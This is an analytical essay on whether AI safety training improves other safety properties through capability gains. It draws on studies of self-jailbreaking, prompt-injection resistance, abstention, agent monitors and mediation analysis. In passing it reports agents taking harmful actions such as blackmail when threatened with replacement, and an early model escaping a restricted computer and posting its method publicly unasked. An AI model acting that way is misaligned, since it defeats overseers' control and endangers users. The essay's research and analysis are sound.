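Longer reasoning helped little on ambiguous requests. An attacker can remove the stated bad intent from a request and ask for general information that has both good and bad uses. Reasonable people may disagree about whether answering breaks the policy, so a model that applies the policy more carefully may still answer.

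Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely to an attack. The model must separate its instructions from other material it reads, a safety policy must exist, the model must know that policy, and it must be able to apply it to unfamiliar cases. They claim that extra reasoning helps only with the last condition. This is a plausible mechanism for the second link, but it works only if earlier safety work, such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment, has supplied the policy.

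*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that more inference-time compute also made smaller open models more robust. But when attackers could see the model's reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Whether longer reasoning helps or harms robustness can therefore depend on how a developer deploys the model.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei et al., 2025) tested models that process images on images that attackers had subtly altered. Extra reasoning helped little if a model had no robustness to such images already. One reasoning model gained little from more reasoning time until the researchers trained its image-processing component on altered images. Then the same extra time helped a lot. Here the safety work makes capability more useful without having to raise it. In mediation analysis, this work is a moderator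 of the second link, from capability to safety, and researchers who measured only its effect on capability would miss the benefit.

### Training in mathematics and programming

Reasoning training is another way to raise capability without safety work. Its effects on safety are often bad.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, compared reasoning models with the models they were trained from, using 313 clearly harmful requests and no jailbreak. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, but after training on subjects such as mathematics and programming, they did so 60% to 95% of the time. The threshold for a harmful answer was low (2 on a scale from 1 to 5), but it was the same before and after training. In many cases, the model's reasoning included a made-up innocent explanation for the request, and the model then complied.

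Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that the damage depends on the type of training. They compared supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates worked solutions, with reinforcement learning where a program checks the model's answers. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, supervised fine-tuning raised the average score by 0.828, while reinforcement learning changed it by −0.019, which is indistinguishable from zero.

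That second average hides opposite changes in different models. On the largest of the five safety tests, with 1,000 prompts, the share of harmful answers changed as follows:

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 9.9% | 15.7% |
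| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

Reinforcement learning reduced harmful answers in a model that gave them most of the time, but increased them in the 32-billion-parameter model that usually refused. On this test, the increase was much smaller than imitation produced from the same starting point. Yong and Bach also found weakened refusals in models whose reasoning training used only reinforcement learning. The choice of method seems to matter, but reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee safety.

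Cho and colleagues offer a theory of when reinforcement learning would change safety. Their model treats each answer as coming from one of several reasoning paths. Let g be a path's chance of success, s its chance of being safe, and β the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Training multiplies each path's frequency by a weight w = e^(g/β), then rescales the frequencies to add up to 1. The change in average safety is

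Cov(s, w) / E(w)

where the covariance and average are over the original model's paths. If successful paths are no safer than others, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

For example, suppose half of a model's paths are careful, with an 80% chance of success and a 90% chance of being safe, and the other half are hasty, with chances of 40% and 70%. With β = 0.4, capability training raises the share of careful paths from 50% to 73%, which raises average safety from 80% to 84.6%. Training improves safety here because carefulness raises the chances of both success and safety. If the hasty paths were safer, average safety would fall.

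However, the formula applies to each prompt separately. Mathematics training changes parameters that the model also uses for harmful requests, and the theory doesn't predict how much those changes affect its responses to them. So the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

### Calibration and knowing when not to answer

Reasoning training can also make models too confident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* tracked Qwen3-8B during reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model became more accurate, but its confidence rose even on wrong answers, and a measure of its calibration error increased from 0.312 to 0.362.

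*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models decline questions that have no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog of unstated weight. It compared two reasoning models with the models they came from on 20 datasets. After reasoning training, the models correctly declined 24% less often on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science. An AI judge that agreed with human labels 88% of the time scored the responses, so small differences between models mean little, but the drop appeared on all the datasets.

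Giving one of these models, s1.1, more time to reason made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat on one of the mathematics tests and got worse on another. The same kind of intervention that helped o1-preview resist attacks did not help s1.1 recognise when it should not answer. Results for o1 were mixed, so this isn't a general rule about longer reasoning.

A likely cause is the reward used in training. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so training favours the guess. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that such rewards bias models towards definite answers.

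Changing the reward or the data can prevent much of the damage. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) added a reward for calibration. Its models were about as accurate as those given ordinary reasoning training and much better calibrated, including on unfamiliar tasks where ordinary training had made calibration worse. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that making 10% of the training data unanswerable mathematics problems taught models to recognise what they couldn't answer, with little loss of accuracy. Raising the share to 50% could hurt performance on answerable problems.

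These tests measure confidence and invented answers, not honesty as MASK defines it, so they don't show whether training on mathematics or programming makes models lie more.

### Ability without the disposition to use it

Reasoning training could improve safety by helping a model apply a rule to a new case or notice its own mistake. In both cases, the model must then act on what it has noticed, and often it doesn't.

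The reasoning models in Yong and Bach's study still classified 95% to 99% of the harmful requests as unsafe when asked. In more than 85% of the cases where a model's reasoning led it to comply, that reasoning had also correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same mismatch between reasoning and response in abstention, where the models' reasoning included doubts but their final answers were definite.

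The robot planners in DESPITE needed both a workable plan and a safe one. Similarly, resisting a trick seems to require both recognising it and acting on that recognition. Suppose a model recognises 60% of tricks and acts on its recognition 90% of the time. It resists 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of them. If training raises recognition to 90% but halves the rate at which the model acts on it, to 45%, resistance falls to about 41%.

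Reasoning training changes a model's habits as well as its abilities, so we can't conclude that capability itself caused the loss of refusals. A small amount of safety training can restore the habits. When Yong and Bach added just 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training of s1.1-7B, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests on their safety benchmarks and kept its reasoning performance. So few examples could not have restored refusal if the added capability had made it impossible.

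The second link therefore looks strongest when a model already has a clear rule and a habit of following it. Capability helps little when the rule is unclear, and methods that raise capability can weaken the habit.

### How close InvThink comes to the whole chain

A test of the whole chain would intervene on one safety property, measure both capability and a second safety property, and show that the effect on the second property came through capability. None of the studies above does all of this.

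InvThink comes closest to answering this question because it reports reasoning accuracy and several safety scores for the same model. Besides TRIDENT, Kim and colleagues used scenarios in which an AI agent at a fictional company can take harmful actions, such as blackmail, when someone threatens its position or when its goals conflict with the company's. The training examples were ordinary conversations labelled for safety, so good behaviour in these scenarios is at least partly separate from what the model was trained to do. Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful actions fell from 7% to zero after both training stages.

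But capability probably explains little of that. Ordinary safety fine-tuning lowered reasoning accuracy from 61% to 56%, yet harmful actions still fell from 7% to 4%. InvThink's first stage left reasoning accuracy at 61% while harmful actions fell to 1%.

TRIDENT's results are similar. Its harmfulness score fell by 1.90 over both stages, and 1.54 of that drop (81%) came in the first stage, when average reasoning accuracy was unchanged. Even if the later 2-point rise in accuracy were real and caused the rest of the drop, capability would account for less than a fifth of the total. The true share is probably smaller, because the second stage rewarded safe answers directly.

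This calculation is rough, since the model may have gained some ability that the four benchmarks missed. Still, the most natural reading is that training a model to think about harm made it safer in several ways directly.

### What a mediation analysis can add

Researchers could instead run the safety training, measure capability and calculate how much of the effect on B disappears when they adjust for capability. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) reports a careful analysis of this kind, with agents' actions rather than capability as the mediators. A study of capability would face the same problem.

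Researchers studied why teams of AI agents sometimes build less safe products than a single agent running the same model. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but the data made it impossible to do both. A team had one manager and eight programmers, each with a part of the job. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught.

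Across five Claude models, the single agent's programs caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than the team's. After adjustment for whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered that it was missing patients and tried to fix it, the gap shrank to 3.9 points. These three behaviours therefore accounted for 84% of the original gap.

On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the single agent scored 12.4 points higher. The same adjustment reduced the gap by 16%, to 10.4 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant. A mediator may therefore explain most of an effect in one setting and little of it in another.

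Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned the work to single agents or to teams organised in various ways, so the 24.1 points are a causal effect. They only observed the testing, discovering and fixing, so the 84% is not causal, as they acknowledge. An unusually careful run might include more testing and also produce a better program for other reasons.

One of their own results shows how misleading such figures can be. With the other factors held constant, programs scored 17.6 points lower in runs where an agent discovered harm. This is probably because worse programs have more faults for agents to discover, not because discovering a fault makes a program worse.

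Researchers who randomized safety training but only observed capability would have the same problem, so they have to change capability separately.

### An experiment that would do better

Both links often fail, so it would be sensible to start with the most promising candidate for each. Training a model to anticipate harm, as InvThink does, might raise capability, and reasoning ability seems to help models resist instructions hidden in web pages. The experiment would then test whether training a model to avoid harmful answers (property A) also helps it resist hidden instructions (property B) by raising its capability.

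A pilot should first check the reasoning gain over many training runs. If it disappears, the chain has failed at its first link and the larger experiment is unnecessary. If it survives, researchers could randomly assign copies of one model to these groups:

| Group | Safety training | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, but the same amount of neutral training | Baseline |
| 2 | Anticipating harm | Free to rise |
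| 3 | Anticipating harm | Held at group 1's level |
| 4 | None | Raised to group 2's level with mathematics |
| 5 | None | Raised to group 2's level with programming |
| 6 | None | Raised to group 2's level with longer reasoning |

Suppose group 1 resists 60% of hidden instructions, group 2 resists 70% and group 3 resists 64%. The safety training's total effect is 10 points, and its direct effect with capability held fixed is 4. If groups 4, 5 and 6 all resist about 66%, capability alone adds about 6 points, which matches the difference between the total and direct effects. This would be good evidence that the safety training produced part of its gain through capability.

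Group 3 is the hardest to create. Researchers could remove the training examples that raise general scores the most, or cut the model's reasoning time until its scores match group 1's. Either method might affect resistance in other ways, so it would be best to try both and check that the results match.

The same stronger model should write the training examples for every group that needs them, so that no group gains just by copying a better model. Every group should also get the same small set of refusal examples, because training on mathematics or programming might otherwise weaken refusals and hide a benefit of capability.

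After training, the researchers would measure harmful answers, resistance to hidden instructions and general capability. They would measure capability with different tests from those they used to match the groups. To separate ability from disposition, they should record both whether each model recognises a hidden instruction and whether it obeys it. Because a model that does nothing resists every attack, they should also check how often the models complete ordinary tasks and refuse harmless requests.

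Each training run counts as one observation, however many questions the model answers afterwards. If resistance varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level requires about 16 runs per group. Group 6 can reuse group 1's models, so the experiment needs 80 training runs. Kim and colleagues used 72 GPU-hours for their two training stages. At that rate, the runs would take about 5,800 GPU-hours. Writing the examples, matching the groups and testing the models would require additional resources.

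## Does a capability-mediated gain count as real synergy?

In the imagined result of the six-group experiment, the safety training raised resistance to hidden instructions by 10 points, about 6 of them by making the model more capable. Researchers who accepted those figures could still disagree about whether work on one safety property had really helped another, or had only produced a more capable model that was also harder to trick.

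In a hypothetical project, a team's work on safety property A raises the model's general capability by 2 units, and each unit adds 3 points to safety property B. The work also adds 1 point to B directly. B rises by 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 points if capability is free to rise, but by only 1 point if a developer or regulator holds capability constant.

How much synergy is there? It depends on the standard:

| Standard | What counts as synergy | Synergy in the example |
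|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Any improvement in B that work on A causes | 7 points |
| Controlled direct effect | Only the improvement that remains at fixed capability | 1 point |
| Interaction | Only what work on A and work on B achieve together beyond the sum of their separate effects | None, if work on B alone adds 5 points and both together add 12 |

### Total effect

The best argument for counting all 7 points is that the laboratory gets all 7. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. We need the drug's total effect to decide whether it benefits people who will keep using aspirin as they do now. A laboratory that will release whatever model its safety work produces is in the same position. Its users are equally protected whether the model ignores a planted instruction because of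 specific safety training or because it reads more carefully.

Measuring synergy by total effect is misleading when the work is safety work mainly in name. Suppose a calibration team spends its budget on a longer training run. Calibration improves a little, capability rises by 2 units, and B rises by 6 points. Calibration work then counts as having strong synergy with B, although any team with the same budget could have produced those 6 points.

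### Controlled direct effect

A direct effect is more likely than a total effect to hold in other settings. In Pearl's example of a contraceptive pill, the pill's total effect on clotting depends on how likely women are to become pregnant without it, but its direct effect does not. Similarly, a laboratory whose models gain no capability from work on A might still get the 1 point.

This standard also suits questions about credit. Pearl quotes a US court ruling that the test for job discrimination is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else the same. The test concerns the employer's own conduct, so it excludes any effect of race on qualifications. The question of what a safety team contributed beyond a more capable model is similar, and the answer is 1 point.

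But a laboratory that lets capability rise would be wrong to ignore the other 6. The controlled direct effect can also miss a benefit if researchers hold capability at a level where the benefit doesn't appear. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If aspirin is held at zero, the drug looks useless. Similarly, training a model to consult a person about suspicious instructions will do nothing for a weak model that never notices anything suspicious, but it might help a stronger model a great deal.

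### Interaction

Interaction matters most to someone deciding which projects to combine. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors*, a paper on public health methods, explains that comparing a joint effect with the sum of the separate effects is the better way to decide how to allocate treatments. Suppose work on A raises B by 7 points, work on B raises it by 5, and both together raise it by 15. Applying each project to a different model gains 12 points in total, while applying both to one model gains 15. McDonald and colleagues found a similar pattern with altered images, where extra reasoning time helped one model much more after robustness training.

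However, this standard can miss real help. In the original example, work on A raises B by 7 points, but the two projects together add 12 points, the sum of their separate effects, so there is no interaction.

Whether A and B appear to interact can also depend on whether we add or multiply their effects. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 attacks on a model succeed. Work on A alone reduces this to 50, work on B alone to 40, and work on both to 15. If we add the separate reductions, we expect the work on both to prevent 50 + 60 = 110 successful attacks. It prevents only 85, which looks like the opposite of synergy. If we instead multiply the fractions of successful attacks that remain, we expect 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 attacks to succeed. Only 15 do, which looks like synergy.

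*Anterior Modifiers in the Emergence of Neurodevelopmental Disorders (AMEND)*, a review of research on child development, warns that the direction of an interaction can change with the scale in this way. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two factors both cause an outcome, the size of one factor's effect will vary with the other factor on at least one of the two scales. Researchers who claim synergy in this sense should therefore choose the scale before they see the results. For preventing harm, the additive scale is usually better because it counts successful attacks.

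### Who controls capability

The choice between 7 points and 1 depends mainly on what the decision-maker can do about capability. A safety team whose company always releases the most capable model it can should expect 7. A regulator who has capped capability should expect 1, because a developer already at the cap would have to offset the extra 2 units, perhaps by cutting other training. If the cap leaves room for 1 more unit, the gain is 4 points.

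A developer can have the same effect without meaning to limit anything. Suppose a company trains each model only until it reaches a target score. The model ends up equally capable with or without the work on A, so the work saves some training and adds 1 point to B.

Developers often have only partial control over capability. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms: Fable 5, with some high-risk abilities blocked for the public, and Mythos 5, with them available to trusted partners. Unlike a cap on general capability, such a block may leave the model's general reasoning intact, in which case B may keep most of the 6 points that come through capability.

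A cap is harder to assess when the safety work helps some models more than others. In the earlier made-up case with two levels of capability, the work raised average resistance by 7.1 points. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach*, a paper on health research methods, describes a way to split such a total into four parts:

| Source of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
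| The work's effect at low capability | 2.0 |
| The work's extra benefit for models that were already highly capable | 1.2 |
| The work's extra benefit for models that it made highly capable | 0.9 |
| Higher capability alone | 3.0 |

To predict how much of the benefit a capability cap would remove, a regulator needs the controlled direct effect at the level of the cap, not the share of the benefit that runs through capability. Higher capability alone accounts for 3 of the 7.1 points, or 42%. But if the regulator holds every model at low capability, the work adds only 2 points, so 72% of the benefit disappears. If every model is already at high capability, the work adds 5 points, and only 30% disappears. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* warns epidemiologists against inferring the effect of this kind of intervention from the mediated share.

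### The substitution test

The substitution test checks whether the gain in B depended on A in particular, or whether any other capability gain of the same size would have improved B as much. If any other would have, work on A still caused the gain, but the link is not specific to A.

In the example, suppose training in mathematics also raises capability by 2 units and B by 6 points. The project then raises B by 1 point more than mathematics training does. The other 6 of its 7 points are still a real gain, since B would be lower if nobody had done either.

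"Any other capability gain" is a demanding condition. Yong and Bach found weaker refusals after reasoning training, which suggests that capability gains often aren't interchangeable. If mathematics training raises capability by 2 units but weakens refusals, B might rise by only 2 points instead of 6. Replacing the work on A with mathematics training would then lose 5 points. The test should therefore include several substitutes that the developer could realistically use.

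The substitution test measures how specific a link is, but the link's value also depends on how much computing the work takes. If the work on A takes a tenth of the computing time that mathematics training needs, it may be the best way to get the 6 points, even though they have no special connection to A.

### A better property is not yet a lower risk

So far, only B has counted. But the added capability may also help people misuse the model, as the results on hazardous knowledge suggest, or let the model do more damage when it goes wrong.

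Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the term "capabilities externality" for an increase in general capability that is a side effect of improving a safety score. They argue that a better safety score makes people safer, all else equal, but that other things often change too. For example, a system that plans further ahead may be more careful to avoid irreversible actions, but it can also achieve more difficult goals, including harmful ones.

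Researchers can sometimes improve safety without much gain in general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that more accurate image classifiers tend to be better at anomaly detection, or noticing inputs unlike those they were trained on. Yet some methods improve anomaly detection without making the classifier much more accurate. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure a method's effect on both safety and general capability.

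A lot can depend on the side effects, as in the made-up project. Suppose each point of B prevents 1 unit of expected harm, while each unit of capability adds some harm in other ways, such as misuse.

| Harm added per unit of capability | Change in total harm, capability free to rise | Change in total harm, capability capped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | −1 |
| 3.2 | −0.6 | −1 |
| 5 | +3 | −1 |

B improves by 7 points in every row of the middle column, yet total harm rises in the last row. Without a cap, the project reduces harm as long as each unit of capability adds less than 3.5 units of harm, but above 3 a cap would reduce harm further. Nobody has measured how much harm each unit of capability adds in a real model, and the amount would depend on who can use the model and how closely they supervise it.

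If someone else would have raised capability by the same 2 units anyway, the project is responsible for neither the extra harm nor the 6 points, and it adds just 1 point to B. A safety team can't claim the benefits of added capability and then excuse the harms on the grounds that the capability was coming anyway.

In practice, a model can also score better on safety while posing more overall risk, at least in its developer's judgement. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic calls the model its best-aligned so far on nearly every measure. In adversarial tests, attempts at misuse succeeded less than half as often as with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic still thought the new model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

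The company compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. A more capable model can do more damage when it acts badly, and its methods are harder for users to follow. People also give it more freedom and watch it less. During one test, a simulated user asked an early version to escape from a restricted computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. If a model fails 60% less often but each failure does three times as much damage, expected harm rises by 20%.

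Anthropic's separate risk report on Mythos Preview rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In a later system card for Mythos 5.1, the company raised its estimate of alignment risk to low after disclosing several incidents, even though the model behaved better than Mythos 5 in automated tests. We can't tell from these estimates how much risk capability added, because they are judgements and the models also differ in their safety training. Still, they show why a developer can't infer its total risk from its safety scores.

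### The dispute over "safety via capabilities"

Ren and colleagues use the phrase "safety via capabilities" for capability research that improves some safety scores without reducing overall risk. They blame a habit of asking what would be useful for safety but not whether it improves the balance between safety and capability.

Before their paper, the phrase was a heading in the risk checklist of *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a study of how AI systems can learn from specialists' feedback. The question under that heading is whether the work advances safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities. The paper answers that its motive is safety, but acknowledges that better models of what people want may also make AI systems more capable. It adds that this could hasten the most serious risks and let more people train advanced systems for harmful purposes.

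The obvious reply to Ren and colleagues is that a technique that causes a safety gain is beneficial even if it works by raising capability. *The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further. A negative alignment tax is the reverse of the safety tax, in that making a model safer also makes it more capable. The post argues that a technique with this effect would probably be better than one that leaves capability unchanged, because competition is driving developers towards more capable models anyway. If the technique improved capability enough, every serious developer would have to adopt it.

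The two sides disagree less than this suggests. *Here are some different things you might have clustered as “alignment tax”*, a discussion of the post, explains that the aim is techniques that developers will choose over others with similar capability but without the safety benefit. Not every capability gain that comes out of safety research is welcome. This aim is close to the substitution test.

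Ren and colleagues accept some links between capability and safety, and count it as a success if a new technique makes a safety property improve with scale. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal as training that ties as many safety properties as possible to capability.

Creating such a link is different from using one that already exists. Suppose a model has 10 units of capability and each contributes 3 points to B, for a total of 30. Adding 2 units raises B to 36. A new training technique might instead make each unit contribute 4 points, which raises B to 40 with no change in capability. This 10-point gain is the technique's controlled direct effect, and each later unit of capability will also add 4 points instead of 3. Ren and colleagues' criticism applies to presenting the 6-point gain as safety progress, but it doesn't apply to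 research that produces the 10-point gain.

Their claim that safety via capabilities does not reduce overall risk is stronger than their evidence, because they didn't measure total risk. Their results do show that better scores are compatible with higher risk, which is enough to reject the assumption that capability makes everything safer. The reply is right about B, but a benefit to B doesn't settle whether the harms elsewhere are larger.

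### Words and facts

Part of the dispute is about words. *Alignment and capabilities*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a chess program. If alignment means doing what the programmers intend, a program that wins more games is both better aligned and more capable. People who agree on how the program plays can still disagree about which word describes the improvement.

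The same is true of "synergy". Two researchers who agree on all the figures for the made-up project may still disagree about whether it has 7 points of synergy or 1, but they will make the same predictions with and without a cap. They can avoid the argument by reporting both numbers and the level at which they held capability.

Whether to call the project "safety research" is harder to settle. Ngo argues in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems better than they describe research. Research often has unpredictable effects, as when Darwin's study of barnacles and finches helped lead to a general theory of evolution. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, and therefore about the label, because they expect different dangers. Someone who mainly fears accidents by incompetent systems will welcome a capability gain that worries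 someone who mainly fears misuse.

The rest of the dispute is about four factual questions: how much the work raises capability, how much that improves B, whether other training would do as well, and how much harm the added capability causes. Researchers can answer the first three with experiments on copies of a model. The amount of harm also depends on who uses the model and what they let it do. Whether the project is responsible for that harm depends on what other developers would have built without it.

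## Should research go to the problems that scale will not fix?

The choice of which safety research to fund also depends on what other developers would have built anyway. If stronger models will lose a fault without special effort, money spent on removing it now may be wasted. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to work on the faults that will remain. Following this advice requires predicting which faults those are, which is harder than it looks.

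### How the argument developed

The idea is older than language models. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. For example, the world is safer if a broad vaccine arrives before anyone can engineer a new virus than if it arrives afterward.

Bostrom also gives a rule of thumb for such choices, called Maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. By this rule, the value of a protective technology depends only on how much it raises that probability.

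The same AI model can both provide protection and pose a danger. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask whether a project improves safety more than safety would have improved by default. They suggest that researchers aim to raise the ratio of safety to general capability, and that more cautious researchers avoid raising capability at all. To choose between problems, they consider how much risk solving each one would remove, how few people already work on it, and how much progress extra effort would bring.

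Ren and colleagues made this measurable. They draw on the "Bitter Lesson", an observation from the history of AI research that methods that use growing computing power eventually overtake methods that make the most of a fixed amount. They expect the same to happen to safety research that patches the weaknesses of today's models. If a safety property closely tracks capability, it will probably improve in stronger models, and safety researchers can work on something else.

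adamk and colleagues add a reason for urgency. If AI systems begin to automate AI research, safety may get only a small share of the available computing power, and researchers should not use it up on goals that amount to making models more intelligent.

A simpler remedy would be to keep the existing tests and ask everyone to compare only equally capable models. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last. Early researchers on corruption robustness, or how well image classifiers work on blurred or noisy pictures, proposed measures that controlled for general performance, but later researchers gradually returned to measures that follow capability more closely. Researchers don't need this norm when they use a test like RMS calibration error, which mostly leaves out accuracy.

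The label "safety research" is no better a guide for funders. Ren and colleagues describe three reasons capability research gets called safety research: a safety team or a well-known safety researcher does it, a company wants to look responsible, or an applicant wants a grant.

### A successful technique should raise the correlation

Ren and colleagues want new safety benchmarks to correlate weakly with capability, yet they also welcome techniques that tie safety to scale. These goals are compatible because they apply at different times.

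If scores on a safety benchmark correlate only weakly with capability, making models more capable isn't solving the problem by itself. The correlation will rise if researchers then find a technique that works better on more capable models and developers adopt it widely. Ren and colleagues give robustness to attack as an example and conclude that research effort could then move elsewhere.

A high correlation between capability and safety can mean either that a problem never needed special attention or that somebody solved it. A funder who always preferred low correlations would therefore penalize solving the problem, which is the best possible result.

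A benchmark's correlation with capability can also change without anyone planning it. ANLI is a set of reading questions that people wrote to fool the language models of the time, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that image classifiers find hard. Ren and colleagues suggest that both may once have measured something separate from capability. By 2024, their correlations with capability were 81.5% and 97.9%. adamk and colleagues report a similar change for truthfulness, and they thought sycophancy would probably follow. The later Gemini results, in which sycophancy got worse and then better, don't settle whether it has.

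A high correlation with capability is also not enough to justify moving research to other problems, because it shows that more capable models score higher but not how fast scores improve. Suppose four generations of models score 60, 61, 62 and 63 on resistance to hidden instructions. The correlation with capability is perfect, but at one point per generation, reaching 95 would take another 32 generations. The robot planners in DESPITE are a real example, since larger models were only slightly better at avoiding danger.

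In the comments under adamk and colleagues' post, a reader asked what the paper meant by the "slope" of a benchmark. adamk agreed that if scores barely differ between weak and strong models, targeted safety work will usually produce a much larger gain than added capability, even if the correlation is high. To judge whether scale will fix a problem, researchers should therefore look at how much scores improve with capability before they look at the correlation.

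The test may also miss the part of the problem that matters. adamk and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark can correlate with capability because it doesn't capture how a safety property might fail to improve with capability. In that case, the score improves with scale but the problem remains.

### Past progress included safety work

A reader called shash42 raised a more basic objection under the same post. More capable models usually came out later, when developers had more safety methods to apply, so those methods, rather than capability, may have raised safety scores. The correlation for hazardous knowledge could also change. If developers start removing such knowledge from their strongest models, scores on the test for it will begin to correlate positively with capability. shash42 added that a benchmark's designers could deliberately lower its correlation with capability by choosing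 which models to include.

In reply, adamk accepted that the correlations do not show causation and may not hold for stronger models or new training methods, but defended them as a practical starting point for asking which problems will persist. adamk also suggested calculating them among models with the same kind of training.

That suggestion only partly resolves the difficulty. If every model in a comparison has had refusal training, the correlation shows what capability adds to that training, but not what would happen if developers stopped doing it.

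The advice to work on problems that scale will not fix is sound for a person choosing where to add effort, but much riskier for a company choosing what to cut. Suppose resistance to jailbreaks rises by 10 points with each model generation, 8 of them from the work of 100 safety researchers and 2 from capability. If the researchers contribute equally and one leaves for another problem, the gain shrinks by 0.08 points per generation. If all 100 leave because the trend looks good, the gain falls from 10 points to 2.

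### The same training at two sizes

A better forecast would come from comparing models of different sizes with and without the same safety training. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) reports a small comparison of this kind.

StepSafe is a language model that monitors an AI agent. It reads each action the agent proposes and decides whether to let the agent continue, ask a question or stop the agent. Training rewards it for letting the agent continue before there is any sign of risk, asking while an answer could still prevent harm, and stopping the agent before the harm becomes irreversible. Gu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models this way, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, using the same data and settings for both. They then tested the monitors on 4,033 recorded agent runs from five benchmarks.

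Their main score, Youden's J, adds the percentage of harmful runs the monitor flags to the percentage of harmless runs it does not flag, then subtracts 100. A perfect monitor scores 100, and one that flags everything or flags at random scores 0.

| Monitor | Harmful runs flagged* | Harmless runs left alone | J | Harmful runs not stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 4 billion | 64.4% | 64.1% | 28.5 | 33.3% |
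| Untrained, 8 billion | 72.3% | 63.6% | 35.9 | 22.7% |
| StepSafe, 4 billion | 73.0% | 80.0% | 53.0 | 27.6% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion | 79.6% | 74.8% | 54.4 | 21.7% |

*Calculated from J and the share of harmless runs left alone.

Training raised J by 24.5 points in the smaller model and 18.5 in the larger one, while doubling the size of the untrained model raised it by 7.4. The trained small model therefore beat the untrained large one by 17.1 points. On this evidence, a developer who wanted a good monitor would have done better to train the smaller model than to wait for one twice the size.

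The other columns complicate that conclusion, because most of the gain from training came from fewer false alarms. Doubling the model's size did not reduce false alarms, but it cut by 10.6 points the share of harmful runs that the monitor failed to stop in time. Training cut that share by 5.7 points in the small model and by 1 point in the large one. So scale was already reducing missed harm, but not the blocking of harmless work. That is a safety problem too, since people are likely to switch off a monitor that interrupts more than a third of their harmless tasks.

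StepSafe also does poorly by Ren and colleagues' second standard, whether a technique makes safety improve with scale. Doubling the monitor's size raised J by 7.4 points without the training but by only 1.4 with it. When Gu and colleagues repeated the small model's training with different random seeds, J had a standard deviation of 0.8, so the 1.4 may be partly noise. The gain with training may be small because another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, labelled the training examples, and both trained monitors came close to Luna's own J of 55.7.

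Much stronger models did better without any of this training. Claude Sonnet 5 had a J of 64.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol 66.6, and both raised no alarm on more than 80% of harmless runs. False alarms were rarer with these models than with an 8-billion-parameter model. But the stronger models have had their own safety training in addition to greater scale, so shash42's objection applies here too, and scale may not be what caused the improvement.

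Results from two sizes of one model family can't show where targeted training would stop helping. The comparison of 24.5 points with 7.4 also isn't adjusted for cost, though doubling a model's size and training a monitor take different amounts of money and work.

### Capability that would have come anyway

The advice to improve safety more than capability has a different weakness. It compares the sizes of the two gains but does not account for which would have happened anyway.

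Many well-funded teams are trying to make models more capable, so if one team misses an improvement, another will probably find it within months. Far fewer people work on safety, so a missed safety technique may stay missed for years. Suppose a project raises capability by 10 units and safety by 5. Another laboratory would have made the same capability gain a month later, but nobody else would have made the safety gain. A rule that compared only the sizes of the two gains would reject the project, even though it brings the capability gain forward by only a month.

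Judging projects by the ratio alone also favours trivial work. A project that improves safety slightly and capability not at all has an infinite ratio. If funders rewarded high ratios, many researchers could choose harmless projects that hardly matter. Hendrycks and Mazeika would not endorse this, since they also ask how important a problem is.

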